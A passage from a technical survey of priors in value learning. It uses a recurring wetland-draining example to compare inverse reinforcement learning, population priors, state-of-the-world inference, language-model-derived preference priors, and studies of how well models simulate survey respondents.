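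Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the reward function averaged over the posterior, so the learner can average first and plan once. But the proof assumes that the probabilities stay fixed while the learner acts. A learner using this shortcut therefore behaves like the wetland learner that ignores future evidence, and drains the wetland at $p = 0.05$.

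For a learner that does look ahead, the width of the prior matters. Suppose it knows that draining the wetland gains 10 in farmland, has a Gaussian prior with mean zero over the effect on wildlife, and will learn the actual effect after one period. Draining at once is worth 10. Waiting is worth 12.6 if the prior's standard deviation is 20, but only 9.0 if it is 5. The learner waits only if the standard deviation is above about 11, and a uniform or Laplacian prior gives nearly the same threshold. So if designers choose a narrow prior because most things don't matter much, the learner will drain the wetland at once under any of these three shapes.

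### Priors over biases

People often act against their own preferences in systematic ways. A person may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a learner that treats every deviation as random error will conclude that the person wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) addresses this with a joint prior over a person's preferences and the ways their choices depart from them. Each hypothesis specifies a utility function, the person's beliefs, the amount of random noise in their choices, and how they discount delayed outcomes.

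An outcome $d$ steps away counts $1/(1+kd)$ times as much as an immediate one. With $k = 1$ per day, someone takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. The prior is uniform over a limited range for each component, and the learner updates all the components together from the observed choices.

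In one example, a person in a small grid town walks to a place to eat on three occasions, going to a donut chain twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because a naive person heading there could give in to temptation on passing a donut store. That probability rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A learner asked to order the person's lunch would choose donuts under the first model and, by a small margin, the cafe under the second.

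Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for similar walks. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it, which agrees with the model. This is evidence that the model's inferences resemble those of ordinary observers in a familiar setting. It can't show that the observers were right, because the walker was fictional and had no preferences to check against.

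A prior over biases can change whether the learner drains the wetland. Suppose that $p = 0.05$ and the learner watches landowners drain three ponds in a row. If each decision favors $U_1$ by 3:1, the odds on $U_1$ rise from 19:1 to 513:1, and the learner drains the wetland. Now suppose the learner assigns a 50 percent chance that short-term temptation drives all such decisions, in which case people are equally likely to drain ponds under $U_1$ and $U_2$. The odds then rise only to about 37:1, and the learner waits. However many ponds people drain, the odds can't exceed 38:1.

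This works only if waiting brings better evidence than further examples of drained ponds. If it doesn't, the learner drains at any odds above ten to one. The prior also has to include the bias that actually affects people's choices. Evans and colleagues model false beliefs and impatience, so their learner would have to explain choices caused by any other bias as noise, a false belief or a preference.

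### Priors from a population

A value learner can use data about other people to build its prior for a new user. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses this approach to explain how children learn moral values. In the model, a child sees people make choices that trade one person's welfare against another's, and infers how much weight each chooser gives to six relationships: self, kin, members of the same group, all people, people with whom they exchange favors, and members of a wider cooperative community.

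The model is hierarchical, which means that it has a prior for individuals whose parameters it also learns. If $W_i$ is the list of weights for person $i$ in group $g$, then

$$W_i \sim \text{Normal}(W^g_{\text{norm}}, \Sigma^g)$$

where $W^g_{\text{norm}}$ is the group's average and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much its members differ. The learner infers the average and the individual weights together, so watching some members tells it something about a member it has never seen. A value learner could use the group average and spread as its prior for a new user.

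In one simulation, a learner observed a society of twenty people in two groups, with most observations coming from its relatives and its own group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group. Such uncertainty can be useful to a value learner, because a wide prior gives it a reason to wait. The greater danger is misjudging an unusual person in a group that the learner thinks it knows well.

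Suppose that five of 1,000 earlier users held $U_2$ and the rest held $U_1$. The learner gives a new user a prior of $p = 0.005$ on $U_2$ and drains the user's wetland before the user has expressed any view. If 1,000 new users resemble the earlier ones and each has a wetland, draining at once instead of waiting gains 1 for each of 995 users and loses 100 for each of the other five. The net gain is 495, but the five lose their wetlands permanently. A more accurate survey of the population would not help them, because the prior already matches the population.

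Even if the learner's first steps do no such harm, it can be slow to recognize an unusual person. Suppose a user's true value for one weight is five standard deviations above the group average, and each observation measures it with an error of two standard deviations. On average, one observation moves the learner's estimate a fifth of the way from the group average to the user's true value, four observations move it halfway, and sixteen move it four-fifths of the way.

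Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the spread $\Sigma^g$ in advance in their simulations, although they note that a learner could infer it. Setting it wrongly makes the problem worse. If designers assume half the true standard deviation, the first observation moves the estimate only one-seventeenth of the way.

### Evidence from the state of the world

A learner can find out something about people's values without seeing anyone choose. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives, so the state of the environment already reflects what they want. Their main example is a robot told to go to a purple door. The instruction doesn't mention a vase in the way. But the robot's user, Alice, has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has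 probably been taking care not to break it.

The inputs are the observed state $s_0$, a model of how actions change the world, a list of features, and the number of steps $T$ for which Alice has been acting. For a set of reward weights $\theta$, the learner works out how she would probably have behaved. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

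An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if she had chances to break it. Suppose someone who didn't care would have a 10 percent chance of breaking it each day, while someone who cared never would. If Alice didn't care, the vase would have only about a 4 percent chance of surviving 30 days, so its survival favors the hypothesis that she cares by about 24 to 1.

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), starts from a Gaussian prior and finds the single most probable set of weights. It then adds the resulting reward to the one the user specified. A value learner would need the whole posterior. Shah and colleagues describe a way to sample from it, but this was slower and noisier in early experiments, so they did not test it further.

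"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares a robot using RLSP with three others in small grid worlds. One follows only the specified reward. The other two also follow that reward, but one is penalized for any change to the observed features and the other for making states harder to reach.

| Task | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
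|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Harvest apples without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Use a battery to keep the train running without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

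In the apple world, the robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted apples picked. In the battery world, one battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that using up batteries was acceptable. A robot that penalized any change broke the train to keep it in the same place.

RLSP failed on the last task because Alice's starting point and destination gave her no reason to pass the vase. The robot avoided the vase when the experimenters replaced her known starting point with a uniform distribution over all possible ones, because it then considered routes on which a careless person would have broken the vase.

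What the robot learns also depends on $T$, the assumed length of the past. If $T$ is too small, many goals could have led to the observed state, so the robot learns little. The robot still tends to learn what to leave alone when $T$ is too large, but it can miss tasks. For example, two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that the person doesn't care much for apples.

These experiments used hand-written features and gave the robot a correct model of the environment. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method by learning the features from data and simulating backwards from the observed state. According to the paper, the state of the environment can't completely replace other information about the reward.

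In the wetland example, the method could prevent the loss that a low prior would cause. Suppose the wetland has survived beside farmland for 50 years, people who held $U_1$ would have had a 5 percent chance of draining it each year, and people who held $U_2$ would never have drained it. Its survival favors $U_2$ by 13 to 1, which raises $p$ from 0.005 to about 0.061, so the learner waits. This evidence is available before the learner first acts, unlike an answer that arrives afterward.

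### A building assistant with a prior over goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested a prior over goals on a much larger problem, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. They studied an assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function but only the person knows what it is. In their version, based on the block-building video game Minecraft, the person sees a plan of a house and the assistant has to work out what to build by watching the person.

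The prior comes from CraftAssist, a dataset of houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger houses and split the dataset into training and test sets. During training, the assistant helped a simulated person build randomly chosen houses, and a neural network learned to predict from the history of each session which block belongs in each position. The prior is implicit in the network's predictions at the start of a session, which are based on regularities in the training houses, rather than written down as a list of probabilities. A search procedure plans the assistant's actions using the network's predictions of the blocks and of the person's next action.

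The simulated person had to behave like a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people in 18 sessions. Two of the models used reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently, and they predicted people's actions poorly. One approximated the noisy rationality that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes. Building alone, it finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 26 percent in three minutes. Assistants trained with the two efficient models helped least.

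The simulated person needed about 245 actions to build the house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26 percent of it. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only about 3 percent. In a study with 16 people, the new assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

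Early in a session, the assistant can do useful work that requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation after the player has outlined it. It also makes mistakes. In one session it built the walls too high, but when the player removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues measured performance over whole sessions and did not count mistakes by stage, so their results don't show how often the assistant goes wrong before it has much evidence.

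Mistakes in the game are also small and reversible. A correct block gains 1, an incorrect one loses 1, and either player can remove an incorrect block. An assistant therefore benefits on average from placing a block that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The wetland learner risks losing 100 to gain 10, and cannot undo its action after a correction. The test houses also came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the prior always suited the kind of goal the person had. A harder test would have included people who wanted to build something other than a house, such as a bridge.

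### Values that leave no trace

These priors are best at protecting things that people could have destroyed but kept. They can protect such things even if nobody thinks to mention them, so they partly compensate for forgotten instructions. But a learner using these priors can't distinguish something people value from something they have failed to change, unless it knows how hard the change would have been. An old factory, for example, may still stand because demolition is expensive. Shah and colleagues note that the reward RLSP infers will usually favor the status quo, while an instruction usually asks for some change, and that adding the two, as they do, is only one way to settle the conflict.

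Some of the most important preferences do not show up in human behavior. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but it is there in spite of what they do, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but think it may become important for more capable systems.

A population prior fitted to people's choices would give little weight to values that are only beginning to spread. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention changes in attitudes to race, women's rights and same-sex marriage, the last within a few generations or even a single one. In their model, learners who only copy the people they care about end up with mixtures of existing values. New values can arise when someone's feelings conflict with their principles, as when a father with homophobic views learns that his child is gay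 and revises those views to fit his love for the child. A value learner fitted to people's choices would have no evidence of this revision until people started to act on it.

New technology creates the same gap for long-held values. Suppose people have always wanted to keep the wetland, but the pumps that could drain it became available only this year. The wetland would have survived the previous 50 years under either utility function, so its survival is not evidence for one over the other. The learner keeps its probability for $U_2$ at 0.005 and drains the wetland.

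## How a language model is turned into a prior over preferences

People may write that they want to keep a wetland long before anyone has pumps that could drain it. Their letters, novels and planning objections might reveal this wish, even though their choices and the state of the land would not. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Knowing what people want helps it predict, although its developers don't train it to find that out. For example, to continue the sentence "The villagers were furious when the company drained the marsh, because..." well, the model needs some information about what people mind losing.

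Designers can extract this information in several forms, but only a probability distribution over utility functions can give the learner a reason to wait. At $p = 0.05$, the wetland learner waits because it takes both candidates into account. If it receives only the most probable utility function, $U_1$, it drains the wetland. It also does so if it receives the average of the two candidates as one fixed utility function, because draining is then worth 4.5 now and 4.05 a period later.

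### Candidate goals with probabilities

The most direct method is to have the model list possible goals and give each a probability. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use it in an algorithm called LAIP, which infers what a person wants from what they do. In their main test, someone is choosing between three restaurants and can't see whether a restaurant is open until they get near it. The algorithm has four steps:

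1. Describe the situation to the language model and have it write 20 hypotheses about the person's preferences, with a probability for each. These probabilities are the prior, $P(H)$.
2. Before each move, tell the model where the person is and what they can see. For each hypothesis, have it estimate how likely someone with those preferences would be to make each possible move. These estimates are the likelihood, $P(A \mid H)$.
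3. Observe the move, and update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.
4. Use these probabilities as the prior for the next move, and return to step 2.

In one case, the person walks towards the Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and turns back to eat at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP gave this hypothesis an average probability of 48.4 percent over ten runs with the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 percent when it estimated the final probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, LAIP gave the hypothesis 0.3 percent.

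These results mostly test the likelihood, because the main experiment gave all 20 hypotheses an equal prior of 5 percent. Gelpí and colleagues report results with the generated prior only in an appendix. That prior could have mattered a lot. The person's moves raised the odds on the correct hypothesis about eighteenfold, so if the model had given that hypothesis a prior of 0.5 percent, its posterior would have been only about 8 percent.

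The calculation in step 3 is best done in ordinary code. The probabilities from GPT-3.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.62 with those from an exact Bayesian calculation when code did this step, but −0.02 when the model did it itself. For GPT-4o, the choice made little difference.

In a second, more open-ended test, the model wrote 20 hypotheses about the tastes of a colleague, Alice, and LAIP updated their probabilities after each of four meals. The hypothesis that her favorite cuisine was "something completely unexpected" ended with a probability of 5.7 percent. It resembles the catch-all candidate that designers might add to a list, except that the language model supplies its likelihood. But the hypothesis still has no utilities, so it can't help anyone choose a restaurant.

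The other hypotheses need utilities too. "People value the wetland's wildlife" doesn't specify whether draining the wetland has a utility of −10 or −100, and the learner's decision can depend on the difference. Designers would also have to get these numbers from the language model and put them in common units.

Alice could order anything, so the model also wrote six possible actions at each step. LAIP compared her actual choice with all six and weighted them by how similar the wording was. The published formula weakens the evidence, because an action that matches her choice exactly gets only about 35 percent of the weight, even when her choice has zero similarity to the other five. Evidence that should favor one hypothesis 9 to 1 can then favor it only about 2 to 1. A value learner using this formula would therefore be more likely to drain the wetland, as it would with any likelihood that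 treats choices as mostly noise.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to propose hypotheses and estimate the probabilities. It automatically selects which of a person's goals, beliefs and observations to model. Across five benchmarks about what people think and want, it answered 80.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.4 percent for GPT-4o alone. This comparison doesn't measure how much the proposed hypotheses reduce the evidence needed.

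Some of the program's shortcuts would be risky in a value learner. It discards hypotheses that seem unlikely, which has little effect on accuracy, while keeping them would increase the text the model processes by 53 percent. But a value learner that discards $U_2$ assigns it zero probability. The program also prefers explanations that leave less uncertainty about the answer. Given two equally complex explanations, one putting $U_2$ at 5 percent and the other at 0.5 percent, it would choose the second, and the learner would drain the wetland.

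### Features whose weights the learner infers

Instead of complete goals, a language model can name the features that people may care about. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, did this in OPEN, a system that learns which news articles someone would like to read. GPT-4 names ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A reader's utility for an article is a weighted sum of its features, and each weight has a Gaussian prior centered on zero. For the feature with rank $i$, the standard deviation is

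$$\sigma\,(1.2 - 0.12\,i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same for all features. GPT-4 therefore decides how much each weight might matter, but not whether readers like or dislike the feature.

OPEN stores the distribution as a collection of "personas", each with its own list of weights. It selects the comparison whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights, and GPT-4 turns this comparison into a question in ordinary language. OPEN then raises the probability of the personas whose weights predicted the reader's answer, fits a Gaussian to the personas using the updated probabilities, and draws new personas from it.

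Because this is an explicit distribution, it can give a learner a reason to wait, depending on the ranking. In the earlier example with a Gaussian prior over the effect on wildlife, the learner waits only if the standard deviation is above about 11. With $\sigma = 20$ and ranks counted from 0, the learner waits if GPT-4 ranks wildlife among the top six features, and drains otherwise. If ranks were counted from 1, the tenth feature would have a standard deviation of zero, so no answer could change its weight.

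Handa and colleagues kept the ten features fixed throughout each session, so their system has the same weakness as a feature list written by hand, in that it can't add a feature that was left out at the start. They suggest that a later version could look for new features when its uncertainty grows.

### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program, as in *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026). The model receives examples of expert and random behavior and writes several programs that should give the expert examples higher rewards. An evolutionary search then improves them by repeatedly picking a program, showing the model examples that the program scored badly, and having the model revise the code. The search keeps the best programs from each round and returns the highest-scoring one at the end.

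The search returns a single program as a point guess. Better programs are more likely to be picked for revision during the search. These probabilities resemble a posterior, but they only guide the search. Several programs may separate the examples equally well but disagree about other cases. If one rewards only farmland and another also rewards wildlife, and the search returns the first, the learner drains the wetland. One advantage of code is that designers can read it before the learner acts and might notice that it doesn't mention wildlife.

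Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a single reward program and use people's preferences to correct it. In one version, GPT-5 writes five candidate programs from a description of a robot's task, and the researchers keep the one that works best. Its output, $r^0$, stays fixed, and a neural network learns a correction $r'$ from comparisons between pairs of short recordings:

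$$r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state and $a$ the action. The justification is Bayesian. With a Gaussian prior centered on $r^0$, the most probable reward function is one that explains the comparisons without moving too far from $r^0$. But the method finds only this most probable function, so the learner acts as if it were certain of the reward at every stage.

In practice, Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1, and rescale $r^0$ so that its standard deviation is 1. The correction can therefore change the difference between two immediate rewards by at most 2. If $r^0$ is more than 2 higher for draining the wetland than for leaving it alone, feedback cannot reverse that ranking.

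### Reward models that read examples

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score, and training it on pairs of responses that people have compared. The result is again a single reward function. What the model learned from text influences the scores, but nobody can look up the probability of $U_2$ in its weights.

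Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, add an explicit distribution. Their model reads some example comparisons together with two new responses. For each response it outputs a utility score and a confidence score. The difference between the utility scores determines $\mu$, the expected probability that a person would prefer the first response, and the confidence scores determine $\tau$. The model's belief about that probability is a Beta distribution:

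$$\text{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau\big)$$

A larger $\tau$ makes this distribution narrower. The model can adapt to new examples without further training.

This distribution covers one comparison at a time and omits the size of the loss. If 95 percent of people would choose to drain the wetland, $\mu$ is 0.95 whether the other 5 percent would lose 10 or 100. The learner also needs to know how an answer would change its later decisions. It could add imagined answers to the examples and run the model again, but the method doesn't guarantee that the average prediction after an answer equals the prediction before it, as coherence requires.

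The confidence scores may not be reliable either. Hong and colleagues calculate the value of $\tau$ that would minimize the training loss if the model could produce any output for each comparison. In their preferred setup, this $\tau$ is 12 with one example and 162 with 16, whatever the examples are about. A model that reached this optimum would be as confident about wetlands after 16 comparisons about politeness as after 16 about marshes. A trained network may not behave this way, but the training objective doesn't rule it out.

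### How much evidence these priors save

In the wetland example, a tenfold higher prior on $U_2$ saves only about two observations, but it can change the learner's first action from draining to waiting. Most experiments measure only the first effect, by counting the demonstrations or answers a system needs before it performs well.

The largest reported reduction in demonstrations comes from Sapora and colleagues, who tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks. They gave GRACE eight expert demonstrations per task and the comparison method, GAIL, 2,000. GAIL trains a neural network to distinguish expert behavior from other behavior. The table shows how often agents trained on each method's reward succeeded.

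| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between others (new task) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| One reward function for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

The language model's prior knowledge probably explains only part of this 250-fold difference, because GRACE's programs read a grid that lists the type and color of every object, while GAIL's network worked from images. The new tasks are the best test of whether the language model had seen the answers in its training data, and on the matching-door task GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward. Learning to open the right door is also very different from learning what people value.

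Cao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they add a prior to PEBBLE, an existing method that learns from preferences. On simulated robot tasks, the usual training schedule requires 5,000 comparisons, which a program answers using the true reward. When the researchers cut each batch to a tenth, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 percent, but it stayed at 85 percent or higher with GPT-5's reward as a prior. The prior also helped when 10 percent of answers were reversed on a button-pressing task, where the success rate was 91 percent with GPT-5's reward and 16 percent for a similar method without a prior.

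A simple reward written by hand did about as well in these tests, and slightly better with reversed answers. The benefit therefore comes from having a reasonable prior, which a language model can provide with less work. In a separate test, where five volunteers answered 400 comparisons in total, a handwritten prior also improved learning.

Cao and colleagues also tried a prior with the wrong sign, which rewarded the robot for moving away from its goal. The robot still reached a 100 percent success rate, because the correction network receives $r^0$ as an input and learned that lower values were better. This suggests that a learner can recover from a reversed prior when its mistakes are reversible. But the final success rate doesn't measure what the robot did before it had enough feedback, and in that time a wetland learner with a reversed prior might have drained the wetland.

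Hong and colleagues tested their model with different numbers of examples on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. It scored 60.5 percent with one example, 67.6 percent with eight and 70.8 percent with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2 percent with no examples, so the new method needed 64 examples to do slightly better. With one example, it was right on only 48 percent of chat comparisons, which is about the same as chance.

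Its main benefit is flexibility. When the examples reversed the usual preferences about safety and honesty, the model followed the examples with up to 89 percent accuracy, which the fixed reward models could not do. A user with unusual values, or one who wanted the model to favor harmful answers, could therefore override what it had learned in training.

In OPEN's user study, about 40 people tested each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues scored each version by how much its predictions improved and how early. OPEN did better than versions in which GPT-4 wrote the questions or made the predictions. However, no version used the Bayesian model without GPT-4's ranking of the features, so the study can't show how much the ranking reduced the evidence needed.

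### Predicting actions is a different task

A language model can also predict or propose actions. Suppose it assigns an 80 percent probability that a farmer with a wetland will drain it. This is a prior over actions, but it doesn't determine a prior over preferences, because different values can lead to the same behavior. Perhaps 80 percent of farmers care only about farmland and the rest protect their wetlands, so that $p = 0.2$. Or perhaps all farmers value the wildlife but 80 percent have debts that force them to drain, so that $p = 1$. A value learner wouldn't drain the wetland immediately in either case, but an agent that sampled its actions from the prediction would drain it four times out of five.

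LAIP uses predictions of actions only as likelihoods, by predicting what someone would do if they had a particular goal. Predictions can also speed up planning by limiting the actions an agent considers, but this is dangerous if the language model doesn't propose waiting. If it only suggests draining the wetland from the north or from the south, the learner drains it whatever its prior over utility functions. Some agents deliberately stay close to the actions of a trusted policy, but they do so to limit harm, not to learn what people want. A later section covers this approach.

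### The wetland with two language models

Suppose the designers use LAIP's method and have a language model list 20 things people might want from the land. The first model they use includes "people value the wetland's wildlife" and gives it a probability of 5 percent. The designers translate this into $U_2$, with a loss of 100 for draining the wetland, and the learner waits.

The second model lists 20 hypotheses about crops, roads and land prices, so the learner gives $U_2$ a probability of zero and drains the wetland. If someone had asked this model directly whether people value the wetland's wildlife, it would have put the probability at 40 percent. At $p = 0.4$, draining has an expected utility of −34 and waiting has 5.4, so the learner would have waited. But a designer who knew to ask about wildlife could have added $U_2$ to a handwritten list without using the language model.

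Chance can have the same effect if designers sample one goal at a time and use the frequencies as probabilities. Suppose the model mentions wildlife in 5 percent of its answers, and all its other answers favor draining. In 20 independent samples, there is a 36 percent chance that wildlife never appears, in which case the learner drains. With 90 samples, the chance falls to 1 percent. A single mention is enough to make the learner wait, because one in 90 is just above the threshold of one in 101.

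More samples won't help if the model never mentions wildlife unprompted. Designers would do better to ask the model what people could lose if the learner drained the wetland. They can ask this without having thought of wildlife, because the question mentions only the action. They could have the learner ask a similar question before any action that would be hard to reverse.

The language model may find a possible loss for almost any action, including harvesting a field. If every such loss received a substantial probability, the learner would keep postponing harmless work. Designers could ask the model one question to find possible losses and another to estimate how probable each one is. The learner's first action then depends on how accurate those estimates are.

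## How accurate language-model priors are, and whose preferences they hold

The wetland learner drains at once if its probability $p$ for $U_2$ is below 1/101. If it takes $p$ from a language model, the model has to include $U_2$ and give it a probability of at least 1/101 to prevent this, however the designers phrase the question. Most of the evidence on whether models can do so comes from studies that compare their predictions with people's survey answers. These studies are relevant when the learner serves one person from a population, because $p$ should then equal the share of that population who hold $U_2$.

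*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the debate to 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that a model prompted with demographic profiles could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys. Santurkar and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that models' answers matched the opinions of some groups better than others.

### Predicting what people answer

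Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A model reads a question and a description of the people who answered it, then predicts the share who chose each option. If $P$ is the real distribution, $Q$ the prediction and $E$ an equal share for every option, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{d(P,Q)}{d(P,E)}\right)$$

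where $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing equal shares scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason made little difference. The models predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas.

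This score is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare views. Suppose 95 percent of people would drain the wetland and 5 percent would keep it. A model that predicts 100 and 0 percent scores 89, while one that predicts 80 and 20 percent scores 67. But the learner drains the wetland if it uses the first prediction and waits if it uses the second. Hu and colleagues adjust the formula by averaging its denominator over each dataset, but the first model still scores higher.

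A newer model also made large errors. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to create a "digital twin" of each respondent in three surveys of 3,398 to 6,700 US adults, giving it a detailed profile of the person and asking it the same questions. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was larger for Republicans (16 points) than for Democrats (14), and larger for Black respondents (15) than for white ones (12.5).

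### Rare views can disappear

An average error of 12 points doesn't show whether a model omits a view that 5 percent of people hold, because that omission adds only 5 points. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When asked how well "stands up for what he believes in" describes President Trump, 14 percent of people answered "not too well" and 21 percent "not at all well", but none of the twins chose either answer. On another question, 98 percent of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, 56 points above the share of people who gave that answer.

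The twins also understated people's indecision. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose "not sure" on 16 percent of opinion questions that offered it, while the twins chose it on 4 percent.

Part of the problem is asking a model for one answer at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, queried repeatedly, often gave almost the same answer every time. When asked for the whole distribution instead, it tended to understate how much people who share an ideology agree with each other.

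In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured this difference on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They compared the percentages three models wrote out for each answer with the probabilities the models assigned to that answer as their next word. Their measure of spread is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. Human answers averaged 0.77, written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and next-word probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. When the models had to predict a particular country's answers, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37 percent of questions.

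For the wetland learner, a distribution that is too flat is usually safer than one that is too sharp, because waiting needlessly loses far less than draining the wetland by mistake. But a flat distribution can look more accurate than it is. One model in the study had seen almost no Mongolian text, yet the percentages it wrote matched Mongolians' answers better than those of all but one other country or region. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly, so a nearly uniform guess scored well.

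Liu and colleagues also combine the two distributions in a weighted average. If $U_2$ has a probability of 5 percent in the written percentages and zero in the next-word probabilities, the learner still waits as long as the next-word probabilities get less than about 80 percent of the weight.

### What later training changes

After pretraining a model on text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this further training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions the models did worse than before.

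Hu and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for giving weight to everything people write, while later training rewards it for concentrating on answers that score well. A statistical analysis supports this, finding that following instructions better added about 6.5 points to the average score and narrower predictions took away about 1.7. The comparison is imperfect because they used next-word probabilities for the original models and written percentages for the trained ones. Written percentages tend to be flatter, which may have hidden some of the narrowing.

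People largely agree on the wetland question, splitting 95 to 5, so later training would probably raise a model's score on it. But a higher score can go with a lower $p$, as the earlier example showed. If training squared the odds against $U_2$, they would rise from 19:1 to 361:1, and the learner would drain the wetland.

Later training may also affect which views a model underweights. Even the best models in *SimBench* often did worse than guessing an equal share for every answer on tests of manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. Their scores also fell when they predicted the answers of a specific group instead of the general population, and fell most, by about 10 points, for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

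*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a shift towards socially desirable answers on sensitive topics. That shift could protect the wetland if people consider it respectable to care about wildlife. It could also hide a preference people are ashamed of, such as not wanting a hostel for homeless people nearby.

### Changing the prompt or the model

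Designers who ask the same question in a different way may get a different prior. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that the probabilities an instruction-trained model gives to the first word of its answer often don't match the answer it then writes. Earlier studies of survey questions also found that the order and labels of the options affect the result.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared the effects of the prompt and the model on these distributions. They asked nine models which of 300 US airports a traveler would fly to, and had each model list the possible destinations with a probability for each. They measured differences between distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

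| Change | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Add a description of the traveler | 0.13 |
| Change the traveler's education | 0.26 |
| Change the traveler's age | 0.33 |
| Replace the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the 405-billion one | 0.36 |
| Replace the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the 405-billion one | 0.50 |

The prior should change with age and education if travelers' preferences do, so those changes aren't necessarily errors. Differences between models are more worrying, because models that disagree about the same traveler can't all be right. The two larger Llama models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30 percent of travelers. Rewording the prompt or reordering the airports changed overall measures, such as how many airports received any probability, by around 10 percent. These measures don't show how much the probability of one rare airport changed.

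Across repeated answers to the same question, the top options stayed stable but the rare ones varied. For flights from Indianapolis, one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model covered 19 airports, and 20 answers together covered 32. Averaging several answers can therefore restore a candidate that one answer omits, but not always with enough weight. If $U_2$ gets 10 percent in one answer out of 20 and nothing in the others, its average is 0.5 percent, which is too low to stop the learner from draining the wetland.

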